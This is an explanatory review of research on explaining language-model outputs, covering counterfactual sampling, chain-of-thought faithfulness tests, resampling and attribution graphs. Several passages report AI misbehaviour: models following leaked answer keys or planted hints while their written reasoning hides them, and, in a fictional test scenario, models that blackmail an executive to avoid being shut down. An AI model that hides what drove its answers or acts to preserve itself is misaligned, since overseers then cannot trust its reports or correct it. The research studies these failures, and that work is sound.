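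The proof is sound, but someone who thinks the random numbers would have been the same under a different prompt will reject its starting assumption. If you bet on tails and a coin lands heads, you can truthfully say that you would have won by betting on heads, because your bet did not affect the toss. In the bank's original run, the random number was 0.82 and the model recommended approval. A larger balance would not have affected that number either, so on this view we should keep it at 0.82 when we ask what the model would have recommended.

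Unlike heads, which means the same whatever you bet, 0.82 can select a different token depending on how the program orders them. At the actual balance, "short" covers 0 to 0.70 and "solid" covers 0.70 to 1, so 0.82 leads to approval. With 10,000 dollars more, a program that always lists "short" first gives "solid" the range from 0.45 to 1, and 0.82 again leads to approval. A program that instead lists the more probable token first gives "solid" the range from 0 to 0.55, so 0.82 leads to rejection, even though both programs produce exactly the same probabilities for every prompt.

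| Actual recommendation | Chance of approval with 10,000 dollars more: "short" always first | More probable token first | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Rejection | 36% | 79% | 55% |
| All runs together | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Beckers gives a general version of this example, in which the prompt and the output can each take two values. A hidden variable can then make the model approve in both cases, in neither, only with the extra money or only without it. Test runs show only how often the model approves without the money, which is 0.30, and with it, which is 0.55. Each figure combines the draws that approve in both cases with those that approve only in that case. Both programs fit these figures. In the first, 0.30 of draws approve in both cases and 0.25 approve only with the money. In the second, 0.30 approve only without the money and 0.55 only with it. No number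 of test runs can show which program is right, because they differ only in what they would have done in a past run if the prompt had been different.

If we knew the exact program, we could work out the answer, but Beckers argues that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the program takes its seed from the clock and the bank ran it on a Tuesday. What it would have recommended if the applicant had had more money could then differ from what it would have recommended if she had had more money and it had been Wednesday, even though she didn't ask about the day of the week.

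Chatzi, Ravfogel and their colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a Gumbel-max sampler whatever the provider uses. Beckers objects that they treat the sampler as essential to the answer, but also as something that can be replaced without changing the model. In practice, the replacement is often unnecessary because, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works this way. This makes the method easier to apply, but it does not answer Beckers's objection, since another programmer could use the dart without changing the probabilities.

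### Is stability worth having?

If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 1,000 and the model picks each with equal probability, stability implies that the model would have given the same number had the prompt differed in some irrelevant detail of wording. On Beckers's view, the chance that it would have given the same number is 1 in 1,000. Many people would probably find the first answer more natural, and Beckers accepts that stability is useful for some purposes.

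He objects that Gumbel noise adds more than stability. In an example he takes from other researchers, three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. A changed input makes the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows both remaining outcomes, and a fresh run gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel-max method gives 0.35 and 0.65. Since the second outcome won the original run, the noise for the other two cannot have been very high, and the less probable outcome needs high noise to win.

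Beckers proposes to impose stability directly, by excluding the outcomes that it forbids and rescaling the fresh-run probabilities of the rest. This works with any sampler, but its averages can be wrong, as the loan example shows. An approved applicant would certainly still have been approved, and a rejected one would have had a 55 per cent chance of approval. Averaged over the 30 per cent of runs that end in approval and the 70 per cent that end in rejection, the chance of approval is 68.5 per cent, but the model approves the changed application only 55 per cent of the time. The Gumbel-max answers, 100 and 36 per cent, average to the correct figure. A bank that wants both stability and consistent averages therefore has a good reason to keep the noise.

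### What shared noise is good for

Holding the noise fixed is most useful for comparisons, because it removes differences due to luck. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of testing two models without knowing they are identical. If each model uses independently drawn noise, one will answer some questions correctly that the other gets wrong, and the tester may need many answers to establish that they are equally good. Sharing the noise makes their answers identical from the start.

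The method, called coupled generation, also helps with models that are merely similar. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. With independent draws, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, the second model is right whenever the first one is, and the scores differ in only 10 per cent of runs. The variance is then 0.09, so the evaluator needs a fifth as many answers for the same precision. In tests on computer science questions, coupling two Llama models of different sizes reduced the number of answers needed by 40 per cent. The reduction reached 75 per cent for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

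Coupling leaves the average difference in scores unchanged, but it can change a ranking based on which of two answers a judge prefers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case with three models and two prompts:

| Model | Good answer to prompt 1 | Good answer to prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent draws | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
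| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first with independent draws, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise. The shared-noise ranking agrees with the models' average share of good answers, which is 70, 69 and 69.5 per cent for models 1, 2 and 3. But people who compare two chatbots see independent draws, so the independent-draw ranking better predicts which model they will prefer.

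Shared noise can also show the effects of small changes. Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama model invent 114 people, with the same median income for men and women. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the text that followed with the original noise. Most incomes stayed the same or moved in one direction, down for men who became women and up for women who became men. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt, editing GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. When they regenerated sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6 per cent mentioned Rome, and unrelated details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

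### When the same word means something else

Software agents built on language models often choose from numbered options, and keeping the same noise can then give absurd results. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the agent becomes more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear.

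The proposed remedy is to carry over the meaning of the action instead of the token. One first chooses an abstraction, such as whether an action is cautious or brave. The method then uses the agent's caution towards the bear to infer how likely it would be to act cautiously towards the lion, and divides that probability among the cautious options in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose the model gives the three options in the lion scene probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the first and third options are cautious, and the inferred probability of caution is 0.8. The cautious options then get 0.32 and 0.48, and the second option, facing the lion, gets 0.2. The method needs many samples from the model but no access to its internals.

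In a test with short biographies, Pona and colleagues altered a model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with their method and in 40 per cent when they reused token noise. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they had set it to preserve the profession. When another language model chose the categories, the figures were 12 and 38 per cent. The answer also depends on the abstraction. Someone who classified actions as noisy or quiet would get a different counterfactual for the same agent.

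*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) keeps Gumbel noise for an agent and extends it to the system the agent controls. When the user's instruction changes, the method holds the noise fixed in both the agent's actions and the system's responses.

### How to word a counterfactual explanation

The fresh-run answer is better for the applicant. Beckers points out that stability favours outputs close to the original, whereas a counterfactual explanation needs a clearly different one. Given her rejection, the Gumbel-max method gives a 36 per cent chance that she would have been approved with the extra money. But if she saves the money and applies again, the bank will make new draws, and her chance will be 55 per cent, the rate at which the model approves such applications.

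Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, turn this idea into a procedure that runs each prompt many times. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and used a classifier to score the mood of each story. Most were negative. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, though a good number of stories were still negative. It is therefore accurate to say that removing "horrible" makes the stories positive on average, but not that it makes any given story positive.

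The algorithm hides one word or sentence of the prompt at a time, generates several outputs and computes a score from them. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the hidden part counts as an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining parts, starting with the smallest. The user must choose the score. An average suits the dog stories, but for a prompt that leads to toxic text in 3 per cent of runs, the share of toxic outputs is more useful.

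The number of runs matters just as much. Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs per test for toxicity but only 10 in their other experiments. Suppose the bank hides ten facts, one at a time, and counts a fact as an explanation if fewer than half of 10 runs end in rejection. If none of the facts has any influence and the true rejection rate is 70 per cent, each fact has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly counted as an explanation, and the chance of at least one such error is 38 per cent. With 100 runs per fact, such an error would be very rare.

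Tests of counterfactuals that a model writes also need repeated runs. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, edits it so that the label should flip, and then labels the edited version. If the model samples its labels, the second label may differ from the first by chance alone.

The bank could tell the applicant: "With 10,000 dollars more in your account and everything else unchanged, our model would recommend approval in about 55 runs out of 100, instead of 30." If the bank estimated each figure from 100 independent runs, the 25-point increase would have a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 38. Shared noise can make the estimate more precise, although the meaning of the answer should not depend on it. Running each version of the application 100 times, with the same noise in each pair of runs, would narrow the interval to between 17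 and 33, as long as the decision depended only on that one word. The interval would narrow less if the reports diverged earlier.

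## Can a model's written reasoning be trusted as an explanation?

Running every version of an application 100 times takes a lot of computation. Many language models seem to offer an easier way to get an explanation, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, often improves the answer by letting the model split a problem into smaller steps, and anyone can read it. Suppose the bank switches to such a model, and its reasoning about the first applicant includes the sentence "Fourteen months is too short to show a stable income." The bank could forward the reasoning to her as its explanation.

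Many researchers already treat a model's written reasoning as an account of what the model computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the central claims depended on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

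According to Barez and colleagues, each step in a faithful chain of thought must matter to the answer, and the answer must depend on the steps and not on some other cause. The text must also mention every important cause, though it need not describe every internal calculation. They treat correct reasoning as a less strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning faithfully.

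### Adding a hint

The most common test checks whether a model's chain of thought is complete. Researchers ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer with the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete chain of thought should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

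Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, including an expert's opinion and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it.

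Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In 10,276 of the runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint mattered, and so did the method of deciding what counted as an acknowledgement:

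| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

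The two methods differ most on hints that cite a professor's belief. A keyword search counts any chain that mentions the belief, whereas Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Any single percentage therefore depends on the test as much as on the model.

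Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the bank sends the applicant only the final report, she may miss the more informative part, the reasoning.

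In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint, whether or not the model followed it. Eleven models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4 per cent of trials. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

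The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. As Mehta concedes, a model may say yes just because someone asked. Also, in many cases where the written reasoning left something out, the omitted material hadn't caused the answer. In one trial, a tag in the question marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag, which hadn't changed its answer.

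Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate only slightly, to 21.8 per cent. An explicit instruction to look for hints and report them raised it to 100 per cent, but the same instruction produced apparent reports in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials without any hint. Both figures may be too high, because Mehta's program counted every reply that contained a word such as "hint" or "notice", and so would count "I notice no hints" as a report. The instruction also seemed to make the models' answers worse. In a further experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent, and theportion of trials in which the models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint rose from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. However, the questions in the two groups were not matched.

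### One chain out of many

Hint tests usually compare one run with the hint to one without. Young used temperature zero, which removes the random draws but also hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. At higher temperatures, a single pair of runs can't show that the hint influenced the answer, just as one rerun couldn't show whether another 10,000 dollars had changed the loan decision.

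A single chain of thought shows which steps the model wrote in that run, and a reader can check them for errors. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text, though most omissions leave no such contradiction for a reader to notice.

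Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission does not make a chain unfaithful. A network does many calculations in parallel, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. They therefore sampled 128 chains for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these n chains mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k chains chosen at random mentions it is:

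faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability came close to 0.9 for a small Gemma model with 16 chains, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, extra chains hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with the professor hint as a sign that the individual chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

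That reading is a fair assessment of the model but of little help to someone with only one chain. If each chain has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it, but someone who reads a single chain still has only a 13 per cent chance of learning about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether chains that had not mentioned the hint affected the answer. They replaced the whole text of each chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one setting in 60 per cent. A chain can therefore leave out an important cause of the answer and still help to produce it.

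The share of reasoning steps that affect the answer varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a step necessary if the answer depends on it. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, between 74 and 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions.

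Reasoning can also convince readers without being faithful. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any statement of the answer. On medical calculations, this raised agreement between the models from 25 to as much as 66 per cent, but some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. Fifteen researchers from computer science and healthcare also rated chains of reasoning produced in four ways, and tended to prefer the kinds that increased agreement between models. With only four kinds, this is a weak correlation, but it fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

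### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one chain is never enough, because a reasoning model defines a probability distribution over many possible chains. There are too many to list, but researchers can use resampling, which means keeping the first part of a chain, generating the rest again many times and seeing how the outcomes are distributed. Macar and colleagues resample whole sentences, whereas Bigelow and colleagues resampled single tokens.

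For the bank's sentence "Fourteen months is too short to show a stable income", the method works as follows:

1. Keep everything up to and including the sentence, and generate 100 continuations. Say that 90 of them end in rejection.
2. Keep only the text before the sentence, and generate 100 continuations from there. Each now begins with a new sentence.
3. Discard the continuations whose first sentence means much the same as the original. Say that 50 remain, of which 30 end in rejection.
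4. Compare the two distributions, 90 to 10 with the sentence and 60 to 40 without it.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

importance = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum is over the possible outcomes a, where p(a) is the probability of outcome a without the sentence and q(a) is its probability with the sentence. In the example, 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) gives 0.31. If the sentence made no difference, the result would be zero.

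Estimates are rarely exactly zero, because random variation can only raise the measure. For example, two sets of 100 runs with the same true rejection rate of 50 per cent give an average estimate of about 0.01.

A larger difficulty is that the model may return to an idea that the researcher has removed. It may start with a different sentence, then five sentences later write, "A little over a year is not much of a track record." The applicant's short time in the job would then still affect the outcome, so the original sentence would seem to matter less than the idea behind it. Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns, which they call its resilience. They regenerate the text from the sentence onwards and look for the closest match in meaning anywhere in the new text. If they find a match, they regenerate again from that point. The resilience score is the number of rounds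 before the idea no longer returns.

They then calculate a stricter importance score using only continuations where the idea never appears. If just 40 per cent of these end in rejection, the bank's sentence scores 0.75 instead of 0.31.

The stricter score has its own weakness, because the decision can also affect whether the idea appears. A model would be more likely to mention a short job history when it is about to reject a loan than when it is about to approve one. Approvals may therefore be more common in runs that never mention it, for reasons unrelated to the removed sentence.

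### Stated motives and real effects

Macar and colleagues first applied these measures to a fictional scenario that other researchers had designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A model called Alex manages a company's email and learns that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm that day. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

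The researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the resulting actions into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important by the simple importance measure, but plans, such as emailing Kyle with a threat to expose his affair, stood out by the stricter one. Statements about survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. These statements were also the easiest to remove for good, which took one to four rounds.

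The written motive therefore seems to have had little influence on the blackmail. But the threat of deletion remains in the emails the model has read, even when the sentence is removed. Macar and colleagues present their result as a failure to find an effect, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

They also tested whether adding new sentences to a model's reasoning could stop it from committing blackmail or exposing the affair to others. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. Most had almost no effect on the final action. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and selected those with the intended meaning. These changed the outcome far more, and for some intended meanings blackmail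 disappeared entirely.

The contrast was smaller in the text right next to the inserted sentence. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent of those it had generated itself. It changed its plan about equally often after either kind, in 64.7 and 67.4 per cent of cases respectively. In mathematics problems the pattern partly reversed, since the model ignored 9.2 per cent of handwritten sentences but 32.3 per cent of its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

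Many earlier studies inserted human-written errors into a model's chain of thought and, if the answer stayed the same, concluded that the reasoning was irrelevant. At least for decisions like these, such tests may underestimate the effect of the text, because the model may have ignored a sentence that didn't fit the rest of the reasoning.

### How an unmentioned hint does its work

Resampling can also reveal how a hint changes a model's answer when the written reasoning never mentions the hint. The model may select the hinted answer at once and then generate arguments for it, or the hint may bias many small choices along the way.

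Macar and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer each exam question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the chain and generated 100 endings. They repeated this, adding one sentence each time, until they had used the whole chain.

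In most cases the share of wrong answers rose gradually as sentences were added, rather than jumping at one sentence, so no single sentence carried the influence. The partial chains misled the model even though the hint was gone, and their errors were subtle enough that the model did not immediately abandon that reasoning. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30 per cent less common in chains written with a hint.

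Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and consider it real, though biased. Zaman and Srivastava reach a compatible result with a similar analysis, finding that part of a hint's influence passed through chains that never mentioned the hint. This is worse for a reader of one chain than a single false statement, because every sentence may look reasonable even though the selection of sentences is biased.

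In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, and it said yes 46.3 per cent of the time on average. For each combination of résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought, then generated one new continuation from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and calculated, for each group, how much the probability of a yes changed on average after the model wrote a sentence from that group.

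This separates sentences that affect the decision from those that only state it. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a no in 99 per cent of cases but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. On one résumé, by contrast, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview him raised the chance by up to 7.5 points. Smaller effects are hard to interpret, since filler such as "Okay, let's see" changed the rate by between −1.6 and +2.0 points.

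The names changed how often the model wrote particular sentences. Sentences it wrote more often for Black women than for white men tended to raise the chance of an interview, and those it wrote less often tended to lower it, in line with the bias in the decisions, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, the presence or absence of certain sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the effect of race and gender, and this indirect effect was significant for five of the eight résumés. The reasoning almost never mentions race or gender, so readers can detect the pattern only by comparing many chains.

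### The limits of resampling

Resampling takes a lot of computation. If the bank's model writes a chain of 100 sentences and 2,000 tokens, each continuation averages about 1,000 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence then takes 10 million tokens, 5,000 times as many as writing the chain. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for later analysis, not for monitoring a model while it works. In the hiring study they reduced the computation by taking only one continuation per sentence and averaging over many chains, but that describes general tendencies, not one candidate's case.

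The method also works only if the answers vary. If the model rejects an application in all 100 runs, whatever sentence comes next, every sentence has an importance of zero. The researchers chose the Qwen model and the eight résumés because the decisions varied. An applicant whom the model always rejects has at least as much reason to want an explanation, but she would learn from resampling only that no single sentence made a difference.

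The scores also depend on what counts as the same meaning. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. Macar and colleagues set the cut-off at the median similarity, so about half of all comparisons count as different however alike the sentences are. With a lower cut-off, more paraphrases would count as the original idea coming back, and its measured resilience would rise. "Her job history is too short" and "Her job history is not too short" may also get similar lists, because they share most of their words.

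Even a perfect measure of importance would apply only to the text. A sentence can change the outcome without correctly describing the computation that produced it, and the text can omit computation that affects the outcome. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table, but its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Researchers discovered this with attribution graphs, which trace a calculation inside the network. Macar and colleagues accept that text and computation can differ, but expect them to agree more often on complex problems, where the model has to write down intermediate results to use them.

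### Training for faithful reasoning

Instead of testing each chain, developers can try to train models to write more faithful ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question. The reader is a second language model, the simulator. A training round has five steps:

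1. Take a question that contains a hint and make a second version without it.
2. Have the model answer both, and keep its reasoning on the first.
3. Show the simulator the first question with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with at most ten attempts.
5. Train the model to produce the successful chains and avoid the misleading ones.

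In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and gave as its reason that eating the donut was a minor matter. It mentioned her opinion but gave no sign that this had affected the answer. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its response to her view, and then answered no. The method improves the model's account of its behaviour but does not reduce its tendency to agree with users.

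Hase and Potts score the result by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognises by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly does not flag, then taking the square root. A model therefore cannot score well by blaming the hint every time. Across four sets of questions, training raised the score of a GPT-OSS model by 31 to 48 points. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator's detection rate rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Merely instructing a model to reason faithfully worked much less well.

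With the rewriting step, the model reached a score of 78 after two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach it. Reinforcement learning lengthened the chains from an average of 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting barely changed their length.

The gains did not extend far beyond hints that supported an option. The score rose from 34 to 72 for those hints, but only from 53 to 57 when a note marked an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy then improved by only about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on hints did not help with these changes.

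The method also treats the answer to the changed question as fixed. Hase and Potts mostly took it from a single run with greedy decoding, so training rewards reasoning that predicts the model's most probable answer. If the bank's model would approve a changed application in 55 runs out of 100, reasoning that leads the simulator to predict approval is scored as a full success, although nearly half of applicants in that position would be rejected.

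Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a broader training goal, of which faithful reasoning is one case. Developers usually reward each answer separately, and this cannot reveal a conflict between two answers that look fine on their own. Pres and colleagues add a function φ that compares answers to related questions and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises:

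L + λ · E[φ]

L is the ordinary training goal, E[φ] is the average of φ over the answers the model might give, and λ sets the weight of consistency. One can test a chain of thought by changing the facts it presents as decisive. For example, if the reasoning of the bank's model is based on the 14 months, one can change them to ten years and check whether the recommendation changes as the reasoning implies.

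Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers are consistent is much easier than specifying the right answer to every question. They also acknowledge risks. A model could become consistent by giving cautious, noncommittal answers, so they keep the ordinary goal alongside consistency. Consistency may also reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility. In one experiment they cite, training for consistency made models more sycophantic, since a model can be consistent by always agreeing with its users.

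The choice of φ matters even more for a model that samples its answers. Suppose the bank's model approves an application 30 per cent of the time whatever the postcode. Two single recommendations for different postcodes will still disagree 42 per cent of the time. A function that checks for identical recommendations would penalise these disagreements, and training could remove the penalty only by making the model always approve or always reject. Pres and colleagues avoid this problem in another example, where a model states how likely it is to answer a question correctly and the function compares this figure with the model's actual success rate over many samples. The bank could likewise reward its model for writing "70 per cent likely to be rejected" when about 70 runs in 100 end in rejection.

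## What can be traced inside a language model and back to its training data?

When a language model writes "70 per cent likely to be rejected", the figure may be correct, but it does not show how the network produced it. To find out, researchers examine the network's internal computation or the texts it was trained on.

The network computes its scores before each random draw, so analysing that computation can explain why the bank's model gave "short" a probability of 0.7 and "solid" 0.3, but not why a particular run continued with "solid". Apart from rounding, the analysis gives the same result at that word for the 70 rejections and the 30 approvals.

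### A readable substitute for the network

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of units they call features. Training rewards the substitute for reproducing the neurons' output and penalises it for using many features at once. As a result, a feature often represents something recognisable, such as Texas. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

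A network with features in place of neurons is a replacement model. On its own, it is a rough copy. For a small test model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the prompts, though the test left out prompts on which the original was very confident. For each prompt they want to explain, researchers therefore correct the copy and then trace its steps:

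1. Run the original model and record its attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from earlier tokens. The copy uses the same pattern.
2. Measure the gap between the features' output and the neurons' output, and add it to the copy as an error term. The copy now gives exactly the original scores for this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores of candidate tokens. A contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.
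4. Remove features that have little effect on the scores. This typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Group features with similar roles and label the groups.

The result is an attribution graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activity 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.6, so it contributes 1.2 to that feature. If a "capital" feature adds 0.9 and an error term adds 0.4, the total is 2.5, of which 16 per cent (the error term) is unexplained.

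In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

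The graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the original model's internal activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model also uses the intermediate step.

### What the graphs leave out

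Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model computes.

One reason tracing fails is that nobody can trace error terms further back. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show how the request led to a refusal.

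Copying the attention pattern also leaves it unexplained. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" back to the letter B in the question, which does not explain why the model chose that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and found that the relevant parts of the network favour tokens with "correct answer" features. With this extension, however, contributions through the neuron layers are no longer linear and may hold only for that exact prompt. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring such graphs, also has some for a small Qwen model in which readable units replace both the neurons and the attention layers.

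The label that researchers give a feature can be plausible but wrong. When studying the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct the label by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no such complete list of loan applications.

A readable graph can also omit real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical network with a known sequence of steps, that this type of substitute can turn a chain of several steps into a set of direct connections. Such a graph might connect Dallas directly to Austin and leave out Texas. The penalty for using many features makes graphs easier to read, but it may also make them less faithful by encouraging these omissions.

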